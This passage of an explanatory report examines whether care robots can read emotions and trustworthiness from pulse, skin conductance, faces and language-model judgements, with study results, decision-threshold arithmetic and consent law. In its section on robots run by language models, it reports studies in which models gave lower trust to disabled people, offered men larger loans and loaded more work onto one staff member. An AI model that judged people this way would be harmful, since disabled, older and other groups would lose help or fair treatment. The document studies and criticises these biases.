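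Other researchers do see patterns. *Towards PPG-based anger detection for emotion regulation* cites a review of 134 studies by Sylvia Kreibig, in which anger usually raised heart rate and lowered its variability. Siegel and colleagues object that the review reported the most common result without giving larger studies more weight. Even if the pattern is real, a robot could not rely on it alone to recognize anger, because fear can speed up the heart too.

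A stronger argument for fingerprints comes from machine learning, which can find combinations of changes that no single measure shows. Stephens and colleagues (2010) and Kragel and LaBar (2013) each found combinations that distinguished emotions within their own experiments. But according to Siegel and colleagues, the two sets of patterns did not match, even though both teams had used the same music, films and methods.

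Siegel and colleagues also argue that a successful classifier would not prove that fingerprints exist. The average middle-class American family had 3.13 members in 2014, but no actual family did. Similarly, software can learn an average pattern for anger that no angry person shows in full. This distinction matters for psychological theory, but a robot could still use an average pattern if it worked on new people. A bigger practical problem is that two similar experiments did not find the same patterns.

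The psychologist Robert Levenson, who defends the idea that emotions have distinct bodily patterns, has suggested that emotions produced in a laboratory may be too weak to show them. A person who is terrified at home might have a clearer pattern than a volunteer watching a film. To rely on such patterns, developers would need recordings of strong emotions in ordinary life, which are hard to collect.

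*Is there consistency and specificity of autonomic changes during emotional episodes?* (Quigley and Barrett, 2014), an earlier review, also found minimal evidence of consistent patterns across studies. It isn't independent support, because Quigley and Barrett both worked on the 2018 meta-analysis. Lisa Feldman Barrett also led the review of facial expressions.

### Why a near-perfect score can mislead

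Stress should be easier to detect than a particular emotion, because the software only has to recognise high arousal. Many researchers test their systems on the Wearable Stress and Affect Detection dataset (WESAD), which contains recordings from chest and wrist sensors worn by 15 people. The participants gave a speech to a panel of judges and did mental arithmetic, which were meant to cause stress, and watched funny videos meant to amuse them.

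Chai, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact Annotations Partially Substitute for Per-User Calibration*, trained a small neural network to distinguish stress, amusement and a neutral state from skin conductance at the wrist. They scored it with macro-F1. This measure first combines precision and recall for each state:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the F1 score averaged over the three states. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would score about a third if the states were equally common.

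| How the researchers tested the network | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| On random pieces of recordings from people in the training data | 0.997 |
| On a new person, with the signal scaled using other people's data | 0.579 |
| On a new person, with the signal scaled using that person's whole recording | 0.696 |

The first score is almost perfect because nearly everything in the test data had a close copy in the training data. Chai and colleagues cut the recordings into one-minute pieces, each starting a quarter of a second after the one before, so neighbouring pieces shared 99.6% of their data. They then divided the pieces at random between training and testing. They included this test to show how much such overlap can inflate a score.

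The second row is closest to the situation of a robot meeting a visitor. The third is less realistic than it looks, because the scaling used data recorded after the moment the network was classifying. A robot could only scale its data this way once the visit was over.

Published studies often don't make clear whether they tested a model on people it hadn't been trained on. Chai and colleagues examined 50 studies that used the WESAD dataset. Only 13 said they had tested on each person in turn after training on the others, and only five said whose data they had used for scaling. Liu and Ning list a study of academic stress that reported 100% accuracy from skin conductance, with the same people in its training and test data.

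Liu and Ning also ran their own comparison on five datasets with 95 people, always testing models on people they had not been trained on. The best model overall was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its average score on the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.44 when they treated each dataset separately and 0.32 when they merged them. If stress and calm were equally common and the model were equally good at detecting both, those scores would correspond to accuracies of 72% and 66%.

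One neural network did much worse on the merged data. It labelled 95% of the stressful segments as stress, but also 89% of the others, so a robot using this model would treat nearly every calm visitor as stressed.

The choice of dataset can matter as much as the choice of model. Liu and Ning cite one method that was right 66.3% of the time on one dataset and 92.9% on another. *DeepFeature* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model to choose features. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, it scored 80 for new people in the WESAD dataset but only 55 for new people in another. It still beat every other method tested on both datasets.

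Changing the device can also change the result. *Extending Stress Detection Reproducibility to Consumer Wearable Sensors* (Amin and Mishra, 2025) compared laboratory equipment, a chest strap, a research wristband and a Garmin sports watch in a new study of students. The laboratory equipment did best, and performance varied with both the device and the stress-detection model. A company that trains its software on laboratory recordings would therefore need to test it again on the sensor its customers wear.

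Reviews of the wider field from 2026 describe the same weakness. *Wearable-Based Emotion Recognition Using Electrocardiogram and Galvanic Skin Response and Instrumentation Audit* (Bulbul, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 studies of emotion recognition from heart and skin signals. Few tested their models on new people, and none on a completely independent dataset. On one popular dataset of 23 people, reported accuracy for arousal ranged from 83% to 98%, partly because researchers divided the data and defined the classes differently. *Multimodal Classification Algorithms for Emotional Stress Analysis with an ECG-Centered Framework* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) concludes that newer neural networks often do better within a dataset but generalise poorly to other people and datasets.

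Another problem is that WESAD labels data as "stress" if it was recorded while a person was giving a speech or doing arithmetic. Speaking changes a person's breathing and heartbeat even when they are relaxed, so a model trained on these labels may partly learn to recognise speaking. A robot using that model might then judge a visitor explaining an emergency to be stressed partly because they are speaking.

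### Smartwatches in daily life

Laboratory experiments compare a clearly stressful task with a calm period. Liu and Ning report that such experiments have found correlations of 0.7 to 0.9 between skin conductance and stress. In daily life, stress is milder, people move more, and many other things cause arousal.

Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025), in *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, tested how well a smartwatch tracks what people feel in daily life. For about three months, students in the Netherlands wore a Garmin vívosmart 4, which calculates a stress score from 0 to 100 based on heart rate, heart rate variability and activity. Four times a day, the students rated the statement "I feel stressed right now" from 1 to 7. The researchers compared each rating with the average watch score in the surrounding half-hour. The stress analysis included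 730 students.

The watch score had almost no relationship with the stress students reported. When a student's stress rating rose by one point, the watch score rose by an average of 0.49 points out of 100, so going from "not at all" stressed to "very much" would raise it by only about 3 points. A rise of one standard deviation in a student's reported stress went with a rise of 0.026 standard deviations in the watch score. The time of day had a far larger effect, with evening scores about 23 points higher than morning scores for the same reported stress.

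The link between the watch score and reported stress also differed between students. The researchers assumed that the individual links follow a bell-shaped curve with an average of 0.49 and a standard deviation of 1.29. If so, about 35% of students would tend to have lower watch scores when they reported more stress.

The watch's measure of sleep duration had a standardised link of 0.26 with how well students said they had slept, ten times the figure for stress. The researchers repeated the stress analysis with time windows from 15 minutes to four hours, and the link stayed weak. Exercise is unlikely to be the main reason for the weak link, because they had removed readings that the watch marked as physical activity.

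A more likely reason is that the watch detects arousal of any kind. According to Gizmodo, Eiko Fried, one of the researchers, pointed out that heart rate also rises with joy and sexual arousal. Illness can have a similar effect. Siepe and colleagues describe a study in which the same watch model recorded higher stress after a vaccination, even in people who reported no side effects.

The students' answers may have contributed too. One question cannot cover everything people mean by stress, and most students reported little of it, which makes a link harder to detect. Garmin keeps its calculation secret, and more than half of its scores fell in the "no stress" range. Garmin also replaced that model of watch in 2022, according to the technology site Notebookcheck. A newer watch might measure the pulse more accurately, but it would still be difficult to tell worry from excitement.

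The study also included only young adults, about 80% of them women, and excluded people with moderate or severe depression. The results could differ for the older people many care robots are meant to help. For example, heart medicines that slow the pulse could hide a change the software is designed to detect.

### Are involuntary signals honest?

Researchers who prefer bodily signals to faces and voices often argue, as Bulbul and colleagues do, that the body produces these signals involuntarily and that people find them hard to manipulate. This argument can sound as if a racing heart must reveal the truth.

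People have some control over these signals. Breathing is partly voluntary and affects the rhythm of the heart, so slow, deep breaths can change heart rate variability within a minute or two. Someone who wants to seem alarmed can raise their heart rate by running up the stairs before meeting the robot, which is easier than faking a convincing expression of fear.

A signal that nobody could fake would still be a poor guide to honesty if honest and dishonest people both produced it. Pupils widen in dim light without anyone choosing it, and this says nothing about lying. What matters is how much more common the signal is in one group than in the other:

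odds of theft after the reading = odds before × P(reading | thief) / P(reading | honest visitor)

In the earlier medicine-cabinet example, 10 of every 1,000 visitors were thieves, so the odds that a visitor is a thief are 1 to 99 before any reading. If 80% of thieves and 80% of honest visitors have a racing pulse, the ratio of the two rates is 1, and a racing pulse doesn't change the odds.

A racing pulse could even be evidence against theft. An honest visitor who has just found a woman with chest pain may be more alarmed than a thief who planned the visit. If 90% of honest visitors and 60% of thieves had a racing pulse, a fast pulse would slightly lower the odds of theft, to about 1 to 149. A calm pulse would raise them to 4 to 99, or a probability of about 4%. A trained nurse might also be calm, so the robot would be more suspicious of one of the people best able to help.

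These percentages are invented. A designer who wanted to use pulse in a trust score would need real ones, measured in the situation where the robot will work, and could not infer them from the fact that pulse is involuntary.

### Comparing a person with themselves

Bodily signals are more useful for noticing that someone has changed. People's normal readings differ widely, so a robot can express a new reading as a distance from the person's own average:

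z = (reading − person's usual average) / person's usual standard deviation

A pulse of 80 is very unusual (z = 5) for someone whose resting pulse averages 60 with a standard deviation of 4, but ordinary (z ≈ −0.3) for someone who averages 82 with a standard deviation of 6.

A robot has to compare readings taken at similar moments. The smartwatch scores rose by about 19 points on average between morning and midday, so a robot that used a morning baseline all day would raise an alarm every afternoon. Movement sensors can help it tell whether a change in the readings comes from walking or from fear.

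Knowing a person's normal range does not reliably help software identify their state. It improved Chai and colleagues' results on WESAD, but had mixed effects on a second dataset, in which 26 people took part in exercise and stress sessions. Scaling the signal to each person in that dataset raised the score of one version of their network only from 0.532 to 0.547 and lowered that of another from 0.513 to 0.490. Measuring people against a baseline period lowered both scores.

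A robot can often help without identifying a person's emotional state. Bulbul and colleagues note that agitation affects 40% to 60% of people with dementia, and that noticing rising arousal early could give carers time to respond without drugs. A care robot could tell a nurse that a resident's pulse had been unusually high for ten minutes. The nurse could then find out whether the resident was frightened, in pain, feverish or excited.

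At the medicine cabinet, the robot has no baseline for the visitor, so it can learn very little from a fast pulse. It may have a baseline for the woman in the next room, if she wears a watch and has agreed to share the data. Her readings could not confirm or rule out a heart attack, but an unusual one would be a better reason to check on her and call for help than anything the robot could learn from the visitor's pulse.

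## What is gained, and what goes wrong, when a robot acts on such readings?

The case for reading emotions is strongest when a robot uses the readings to offer help, and most of the dangers come from using them to withhold it. An unusual pulse is a good reason for a robot to check on a woman in the next room, because a needless check would do her little harm. Refusing someone's request because of the same reading could do serious harm.

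### What a care robot could notice

Suppose a care robot asks a patient whether he is in pain, and he says no while gripping the bed rail and taking short breaths. A robot that processed only his words would record that he was not in pain. Another patient might look lost when asked to choose a meal. A third might agree in a flat voice to give her bank card to a nephew who is standing over her. A good nurse would ask all three again, the third after her nephew had left. A robot that noticed the same signs could do so too, or call the nurse.

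Wagner and Briscoe (2017) argue in *Psychological Modeling of Humans by Assistive Robots* that a robot should adapt its help to a patient's mood, personality and abilities, and should recognise when the patient is deceiving it. Their reasons are that illness can impair a patient's judgement and strong emotion can lead people to make decisions that seem irrational. If the robot ignores changes in mood, patients may not want to use it, and some may even injure themselves to stop it helping. The chapter draws on research into emotion and decision-making, but it doesn't test a robot with all these abilities.

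Wagner and Briscoe also describe how easily a robot could misread people. An awkward posture may indicate aggression or an injury, so a robot might keep away from a patient with a broken hip because it mistook the injury for aggression. A smile can be a greeting or a sign of pleasure at seeing someone hurt. They recommend combining several signals and taking the situation and the person's culture into account. They expect that care robots may sometimes have to restrain patients to prevent self-harm, so mistakes could be serious.

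### A robot that responds to frustration

In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, Heron and Lau (2026) tested whether it helps for a robot to adapt to a person's apparent state. At Laurentian University in Canada, 29 people each worked with a Misty II, a mobile social robot, to investigate the disappearance of another robot. They first had to identify a culprit among 24 suspects by asking Misty yes-or-no questions. They then searched technical logs for the missing robot's location, with Misty's help if they wanted it. Nobody controlled the robot or corrected its mistakes.

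One version of the robot answered questions and checked in briefly after long silences. The responsive version also offered help without being asked, and changed what it said when software detected an emotion such as frustration. The software worked from a transcript of the person's words and did not use their face or tone of voice. The main results cover 24 people.

| | Neutral robot | Responsive robot |
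|---|---|---|
| Trust people felt while working with the robot (0–100) | 39 | 67 |
| How reliable people judged the robot to be (0–100) | 59 | 77 |
| Average task accuracy | 60% | 66% |
| People who identified the culprit | 3 of 10 | 9 of 14 |

People trusted the responsive robot more, but chance could explain the differences in task performance. The table leaves out five people whose speech the robot mostly failed to understand. After allowing for people's English and their attitudes to robots, Heron and Lau estimated that responsiveness raised the first trust score by about 15 points. When they included the five omitted people, the estimate fell to about 7, with a plausible range from −2 to 17.

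The pilot also can't show that detecting emotion caused the improvement, because the responsive robot was more helpful in other ways. It reasoned aloud with people in 37% of exchanges, compared with 12% for the neutral robot, and gave less misleading guidance. It offered encouragement in 36% of exchanges but detected frustration less than once per session on average, so detected frustration can't have prompted most of the encouragement. A robot that encouraged everyone might have done as well.

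Higher trust also has drawbacks if the robot isn't more accurate. In the pilot, people's overall trust was not clearly related to how well they had done the task. Wagner and Briscoe describe an experiment in which 87% of older adults followed a robot's prompts to eat, and another in which two-thirds of people poured orange juice over a plant because a robot asked them to. A patient who likes a warm, encouraging robot may go along with it even when it has misread her.

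### Fear, calm and suspicion

If the robot at the medicine cabinet distrusted frightened people, it would be more likely to refuse an honest visitor when the woman's need was greater. The visitor would probably be more afraid if the woman had collapsed than if she had a headache. Tests on everyday requests could miss this problem, because the worst errors would occur in rare emergencies.

A robot that treated distress as a sign of honesty would make the opposite error. *Autistic Adults May Be Erroneously Perceived as Deceptive and Lacking Credibility* (Lim, Young and Brewer, 2021) cites a combined analysis of 20 studies in which observers found rape victims more credible if they cried than if they smiled or showed little emotion. A robot that learned from such judgements could disbelieve someone who was numb from shock.

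People with bad intentions may also be calm, like a thief who planned the visit or a nephew who has been taking his aunt's money for years. If the robot skipped its usual checks on calm people, reading emotions would make theft easier.

Suspicion can also create the signs the robot is looking for. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 10 of every 1,000 visitors are thieves, and that a stress reading picks out 80% of thieves and 10% of honest people. After the first such reading, the robot questions the visitor sharply. Honest people find this upsetting, and from then on 80% of them also show stress at each reading. If the robot still assumes that only 10% of honest people would, its estimate goes badly wrong:

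| Stress readings in a row | Robot's estimate that the visitor is a thief | Actual share who are thieves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 39% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 84% | 7.5% |
| 4 | 98% | 7.5% |

The later readings don't help distinguish thieves from honest people, because both now react the same way. The figures are invented, but Lee and colleagues' work on gestures suggested that a robot's manner could plausibly have this kind of effect. A designer could prevent the loop by making the robot ignore signs of stress that appear after it starts questioning someone.

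A low score can also affect later meetings. Lim and colleagues explain that people often confuse someone's general honesty with whether they are telling the truth on one occasion, so they may expect a person they consider untrustworthy to lie every time. A robot would make a similar mistake if it saved a momentary reading as part of a person's trust score. Suppose a daughter arrives upset after a quarrel at work, and the robot stores the 7.5% estimate from the example above. Another stressed reading the next day would raise the estimate to 39%. If the robot then refuses her requests, it never sees the good results that would correct her score.

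Wagner and Briscoe suggest that a robot could begin with a model of the type of person a new patient resembles, then adjust it with experience, so the first score may not come from the patient's own behaviour. This could help a robot that knows nothing else about the patient, but a wrong starting model may persist if it leads the robot to avoid them.

### People whose faces and behaviour differ

These errors would not affect everyone equally. An international study that Lim and colleagues cite found that people most often associate lying with looking away and fidgeting. Research has found no evidence that either behaviour indicates lying. Autistic people tend to look away more than others, and many make repetitive movements.

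To find out whether this leads to false suspicion, the researchers filmed 30 autistic and 29 non-autistic adults answering questions about an envelope said to contain $20. None of them had taken the money, and all of them truthfully said so. The researchers then asked 1,410 people to watch one video each and rate how truthful or credible the person was. *The Brunswik Lens Model*, a later article on deception and autism, reports that viewers judged the autistic adults more deceptive than the non-autistic adults.

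The judges were people, but a robot trained on their ratings would learn the same bias. According to Lim and colleagues, the bias arises partly because people look for a reason when someone behaves unexpectedly, and may decide that the person is being deceptive. A robot whose software treats unusual behaviour as suspicious, as one version of iCub's lie detector did, would make the same mistake.

Autistic people may also express emotions in ways that software trained mainly on non-autistic people would misread. In *Mismatching Expressions*, Keating, Sowden‐Carvalho and colleagues (2026) used motion capture to record 25 autistic and 26 non-autistic adults posing anger, happiness and sadness. They transferred the movements to a standard digital face so that differences in face shape would not affect the comparison. Autistic participants used their mouths more and their eyebrows less to show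 anger, and their smiles were smaller and did not reach the eyes. A recogniser that relied on lowered brows could miss their anger, and one that relied on smiles that reach the eyes ("Duchenne" smiles) could miss their happiness. The expressions were posed, so spontaneous ones might differ in other ways.

Parkinson's disease can reduce movement in the face and make the voice quiet and flat. A person with the condition may be amused, frightened or in pain while a camera detects a neutral face. Dementia can make people contradict themselves or forget what they have just said. A woman with dementia who says she hasn't eaten may be wrong without lying, and a robot that lowered its estimate of her honesty would misunderstand what she needs. Many of the people care robots are meant to help have one of these conditions.

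Age can influence an AI model's judgement even when a person's expression is neutral. Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026) made 500 artificial portraits for *StylisticBias* and asked six AI models to describe each face by choosing one word from pairs such as "competent" and "incompetent". The models judged elderly and obese faces less favourably. The chance of a favourable word varied more between age groups (an average standard deviation of 7.5 percentage points) than between ethnic groups (3.8) or between men and women (3.0).

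The researchers also changed one feature of each portrait at a time, such as the person's hair, glasses or clothes. These changes strongly affected whether the models called someone stylish or wealthy, but on average they hardly affected whether the models called someone honest or trustworthy. That is reassuring if a robot has to judge a visitor in worn clothes. But the models had to choose a word for every face, although a portrait gives no good evidence of honesty. *FairLens (2026)*, a test of fairness in models that process images, applies a better standard by expecting a model to decline to answer when it has too little evidence.

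Culture affects both what people express and how others interpret it. In some cultures, people lower their eyes to show respect, which a robot could mistake for evasion. Language can cause problems too. In the Misty pilot, the researchers linked failures in speech recognition to some participants' spoken English, which was less fluent than the screening had suggested. A robot that works from a transcript can't adapt to people whose speech it fails to recognise.

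### Robots run by language models

A language model that decides what a robot does may treat people differently because of a personal trait, even if it doesn't try to read their emotions. In an early test, reported in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) asked two models how much a manufacturing robot should trust various people. GPT-3.5 gave low trust to people described as "blind", "paralyzed", "mute" and "gypsy", but not to people described as "nonspeaking" or "Romani". Those two words describe the same groups as "mute" and "gypsy", which many people find insulting.

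Those models date from 2022 and 2023, and newer ones are far more capable. But making robots better at recognising people would not solve the problem, because the model lowered its trust in response to traits, such as blindness, that the prompt stated directly. *AccessEval (2025)* reports that larger language models make fewer factual errors about disability but are not reliably less negative or less prone to stereotypes.

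*A closer look at how large language models trust humans* includes more recent models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. When recommending a loan, most of the models suggested about $5,000 more for a man than for a woman. Several also offered more money to older people or to Jewish people. The 1,000 human participants showed weaker and less consistent biases. But personal traits had little effect on how long the models would leave someone to babysit. A robot's maker therefore can't assume that a model that is fair in one kind of decision will be fair in another.

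Bias can also affect the way a robot talks about care. In *Encoding Inequity*, Korpan (2025) gave GPT-4o 138 labels for people, such as "person with dementia", and asked it to imagine being a caregiving robot for them. Its descriptions were less positive for disabled people, and used shorter sentences for labels about disability or age. Some of the difference in tone may come from necessary words such as "pain". The experiment tested only descriptions, so it doesn't show whether a robot would provide worse care.

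In *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot that had to deliver a document about leave to one of two staff members whose offices were equally far away. One was "Tom, 25 years old, Asian" and the other "Mary, 55 years old, American". Over 100 runs, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1 consistently chose Mary, which would leave her with more work. The researchers suggest that the models chose her because she seemed more experienced. Since Tom and Mary differed in several ways, the test can't show which trait was responsible.

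They measured unfairness by comparing how likely each person was to get the job. For two people, the measure comes down to:

unfairness = ln(higher probability / lower probability)

If the robot chose Mary 80% of the time and Tom 20%, the result would be ln(4), or about 1.39. An equal split would give 0.

To reduce unfairness, Liu and colleagues randomly altered the age, gender and race in the records before passing them to the model. A number called ε controls how much an altered record can reveal. Any given altered record is at most e<sup>ε</sup> times as likely to be produced from one person's real record as from another's, which is about 20 times when ε is 3 and 1.1 times when ε is 0.1. As the researchers lowered ε, the robot shared the work more evenly.

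This method suits written records better than cameras, since a face or voice can reveal a person's age even if the record does not. The researchers also warn that some decisions, such as clinical ones, need accurate information about the person. A care robot could hide a resident's age when deciding whom to believe but use it when checking a dose.

### How sure should a robot be before it refuses?

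A robot can't avoid every error, but its designers can decide which errors matter most. Let p be the chance that a person is untrustworthy, L the loss if the robot trusts them wrongly, and C the loss if it refuses them wrongly. The right decision costs nothing. The expected losses are then:

- Trust the person: p × L
- Refuse the person: (1 − p) × C

The robot should refuse only if trusting has the higher expected loss:

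pL > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(C + L) > C, so the robot should refuse only if:

p > C / (C + L)

If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50%. It rises as wrongly refusing someone becomes more harmful.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss is 10 if a thief takes the painkillers from the medicine cabinet and 90 if the woman goes without her heart tablets. The robot should then keep the cabinet locked only if the chance that the visitor is a thief is above 90 / (90 + 10), or 90%. In the earlier example, a visitor who showed stress once had only a 7.5% chance of being a thief, so the robot should unlock the cabinet.

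The same rule can favour refusal when little is at stake for an honest person. If a visitor wants a painkiller for their own mild headache, and refusing has a loss of only 0.5, the threshold drops to about 5%. At the same 7.5%, the robot would then be justified in refusing, unless it could easily check the request.

In an emergency, the threshold for refusing a request is much higher. Suppose someone asks the robot to call an ambulance. A needless call has a loss of 1, and failing to call when somebody is dying has a loss of 500. The robot should refuse only if it is more than 99.8% sure the request is false. If 1% of such requests are false, the evidence would have to multiply the odds of a false request by almost 50,000 to reach that threshold. The stress reading in the example multiplies them by 8, and iCub's pupil readings in the card game would multiply them by about 3.4, so no emotion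 reading of this quality should stop the call.

The rule depends on a realistic value for p. A trust score of 0.4 does not mean a 60% chance of theft unless someone has tested the score against what people did. Someone also has to decide how large each loss is, and that person may not be the one who suffers it. A company might hear about every theft but never about the honest visitors its robot turned away, and so set C too low.

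### Limits on what a reading can do

The best way to limit the harm is for the robot to respond to a reading with a question or a check, but never with a refusal. Suppose that the robot can speak to the woman before unlocking the cabinet, that doing so always reveals the truth, and that the delay counts as a loss of 0.5. The table gives the expected loss of each action, with the lowest in bold.

| Chance that the visitor is a thief | Unlock | Check first | Refuse |
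|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | **0.1** | 0.5 | 89.1 |
| 7.5% | 0.75 | **0.5** | 83.3 |
| 84% | 8.4 | **0.5** | 14.4 |
| 98% | 9.8 | **0.5** | 1.8 |

A stress reading is a reason for the robot to check, but even an estimate of 98% doesn't justify refusing without checking. Checking also protects people from the suspicion loop, which can produce estimates that high for honest visitors. If the woman doesn't answer, the robot has a reason to call for help.

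Checks are only worthwhile if the readings are accurate enough. With the same losses, and 10 thieves among 1,000 visitors, the totals would be:

| Policy | Total loss |
|---|---|
| Unlock for everyone | 100 |
| Check everyone | 500 |
| Check people who show stress (80% of thieves, 10% of honest visitors) | about 74 |
| Check people flagged with iCub's card-game error rates (57% of liars, 17% of truthful people) | about 130 |

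With iCub's error rates, the robot would do worse than if it trusted everyone, because it would delay too many honest people and still miss four of the ten thieves. If a theft were 20 times as harmful, checking everyone would cause a total loss of 500, while relying on iCub's readings would cause a loss of about 950. For dangerous drugs, checking every visitor could therefore be both safer and fairer than using emotion recognition.

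Fairness matters because even polite questions can become a burden. If two honest residents each make ten requests a day, and the robot misreads one of them 10% of the time and the other 40%, it will question the first about once a day and the second about four times. The wording also matters, because "Can I speak to her?" is easier for an honest visitor to deal with than "Why are you nervous?" and less likely to add stress. Wagner and Briscoe cite research in which people questioned by a robot remembered events more accurately despite misleading information, which suggests that robots could be good at asking neutral questions.

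The 99.8% threshold implies that the robot should ignore emotion readings in an emergency, but a thief could exploit this rule by inventing an emergency. The robot can reduce this risk by responding in ways that would do little harm if the story were false. It can call an ambulance and go to the woman at once, and it could release her heart tablets while keeping the opioids in a separate locked drawer.

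Readings should also expire, because fear and anger pass. A robot might delete a stress reading when the visitor leaves, so that the daughter who had a bad day at work starts afresh the next morning. But it could then miss a pattern, such as a patient who seems frightened whenever the same relative visits. The robot could report such a pattern to a nurse without lowering its trust in either person. Wagner and Briscoe also warn that someone could use a robot's detailed knowledge of a patient to manipulate or coerce them, and keeping less data would reduce that danger.

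If a robot tells people how it has read their emotions, they can correct it. It could say, "You sound worried. Have I got that right?" An explanation can change how others judge a person. Lim and colleagues describe an experiment in which mock jurors considered a defendant more honest and less guilty if they knew he was autistic. But nobody should have to reveal a diagnosis to get help from a robot, and a thief can give a false explanation. Sympathetic remarks may also increase people's trust in the robot, whether or not the remarks are accurate. In the Misty pilot, people trusted the robot more when it expressed empathy more often, although this correlation doesn't prove that empathy was the cause.

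Asking a human helps most when that person can find out something the robot can't. A nurse can examine a patient, and a neighbour may know the visitor. But a human who only watches the video may make the same mistakes as the people who judged the autistic adults. The robot should therefore tell the nurse what has happened, for example that a visitor has asked for heart tablets and the woman isn't answering, and leave out its trust score. Nobody may reply at three in the morning, so the designers have to decide in advance what the robot will do in that case. With the losses used here, it should call an ambulance and release the heart tablets.

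## What consent is needed, and what does the law require?

An owner who understands how a robot reads emotions can consent to it, but consent protects visitors, children, people with dementia and workers much less. Laws in Europe, the United States and China protect some of these people, mainly when an employer, a school or a company uses the technology. As of December 2026, most of those laws don't restrict what a family does with its own robot at home.

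### Three things to accept or refuse

The visitor at the medicine cabinet could object to the robot recording them with its camera and microphone, inferring from the recording that they are afraid, or treating them differently as a result, perhaps by asking more questions. Accepting one of these doesn't mean accepting the others. Most people would understand that a robot needs a camera to avoid walking into them, but they might object if software used the same pictures to judge their mood.

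| What the person refuses | What the robot can still do |
|---|---|
| Being sensed | Keep its distance, or use a cruder sensor that detects only that something is in the way |
| Having an emotion inferred | Move around safely, understand speech and carry out requests |
| Being treated differently | Show the reading to the person, but not use it to choose an action |

A woman might want her robot to measure her pulse and call for help if it is abnormal, but not want software to keep a diary of her moods. Or she might like the diary but not want her daughter to see it. A consent form that mentions only "using sensor data to improve your experience" doesn't distinguish between these uses.

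The purpose of emotion recognition can also change after someone has agreed to it. An owner who agreed to it for company and comfort has not agreed to let the robot use her mood to decide whether to believe her, so the maker should ask for her consent again before adding that feature.

### Who can give valid consent?

Consent is valid only if people have the relevant information, understand it, can refuse without being penalised and can change their minds later. Information alone doesn't guarantee understanding. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who agrees to a "tissue removal" without realising that the surgeon will take out a whole organ. A robot's owner could misunderstand "emotional personalisation" just as badly. A useful explanation would cover what the robot records, how often its readings are wrong, what they affect, who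 can see them and when the robot deletes them.

The table applies the four conditions to six people.

| | Information | Understanding | Free choice | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | In the manual, if the maker publishes error rates | Likely, if the explanation is plain | Can buy a different robot | Can change the settings |
| Visitor | Usually none | No time to ask questions | Can leave, unless someone needs help | Has no access to the settings |
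| Child | Goes to the parents | Depends on age | Parents usually decide | May not know it is possible |
| Person with dementia | Needs short, repeated explanations | Can vary from day to day | May depend on carers | May forget having agreed |
| Care-home resident | May be buried in a long contract | Likely, if someone explains it | Can't easily move elsewhere | May fear worse care |
| Worker | Comes from the employer | Likely, if the explanation is plain | May fear losing the job | May fear the same |

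The owner comes closest to meeting all four conditions, but can't consent for anyone else. A notice on the front door would inform some visitors, but someone running in to help a woman with chest pain has no time to read it and can't reasonably walk away. The robot should therefore be able to deal with such a visitor without reading their emotions.

Parents can consent for a young child, although the child's own objection should still count. Berzuk and colleagues cite research in which children saw robots as friends and told them secrets they would not tell an adult. A child may know the robot has a microphone but not realise that a parent can listen to the recording. When a friend comes to play, the host parents have no authority to consent for the visiting child.

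Dementia does not by itself make someone unable to consent. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 treats capacity as specific to each decision. A person has capacity if they can understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it up and communicate a choice. A woman with dementia might be able to decide whether she wants a robot in her bedroom, but not whether software may estimate her mood from her voice.

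If she can't decide, someone else may have to decide for her, in her best interests. That person should have nothing to gain, unlike the nephew who wants her bank card. She could also record her wishes early in the illness, while she can still weigh them. If she later turns the robot to face the wall, her carers should normally treat this as a refusal, even if she agreed years before.

A care-home resident may understand what they are agreeing to and still have little choice. Berzuk and colleagues discuss "contracts of adhesion", which a customer must accept or reject as a whole. A family that needs the service may feel obliged to accept, and courts rarely interfere with these contracts. For a resident's consent to be free, the home would have to offer the same care without emotion recognition, for example by having a nurse look in as often as the robot would.

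Workers, including those who work in someone else's home, have a similar problem because their employer controls their pay. A care worker who visits an elderly man every morning may spend hours in front of his family's robot, and may worry that the family will ask for a different worker if she objects.

### When information is not enough

Berzuk and colleagues, who are computer scientists and legal scholars at the University of Manitoba, argue that even well-informed adults may be unable to give meaningful consent to a social robot. Their argument has three main steps:

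1. Social robots have faces, voices and movements that people associate with living things. People respond to these instinctively, and even infants follow a robot's gaze. Knowing that the robot is a machine does not stop the response.
2. This response gives people a false idea of what the robot can do. They may believe that it cares about them, or that it can't see them when its eyes are closed, although it may have a camera somewhere else.
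3. It also puts pressure on their choices. People may feel that they owe the robot a polite answer, as they would a person, and they may trust its advice because it comes from a computer.

A person could therefore know all the facts and still make a choice that doesn't reflect those facts. In one experiment that Berzuk and colleagues describe, researchers told participants that they could stop a boring task at any time. When participants tried to stop, a robot urged them to continue, and almost half obeyed. In another, a robot persuaded passers-by to help it for nearly 30% longer by using a script that matched their cultural background. Research on data privacy also suggests that people's choices often don't match their stated preferences.

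Berzuk and colleagues compare makers of social robots to bars. A bar profits when its customers drink more, and alcohol weakens their judgement, so the law gives the bar a duty to protect them. By the same reasoning, a company that profits from people's attachment to a robot should not be able to rely on a warning label. The argument is stronger for a robot that reads emotions, because it could ask when someone is most likely to agree.

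One reply is that the experiments measured whether people obeyed a robot, not whether they consented to emotion recognition. People may have continued the boring task partly because they had promised to help the researchers. *Knowledge Isn't Power* reports no new experiment, so it doesn't show how often a robot's manner changes people's decisions about their data.

A family can also consent before the robot arrives, after discussing it with a nurse or reading a plain form. They would feel less pressure to agree without a friendly robot in front of them to disappoint. The owner might still find it hard to switch off the emotion readings after becoming fond of the robot, and a yearly review with a person could help.

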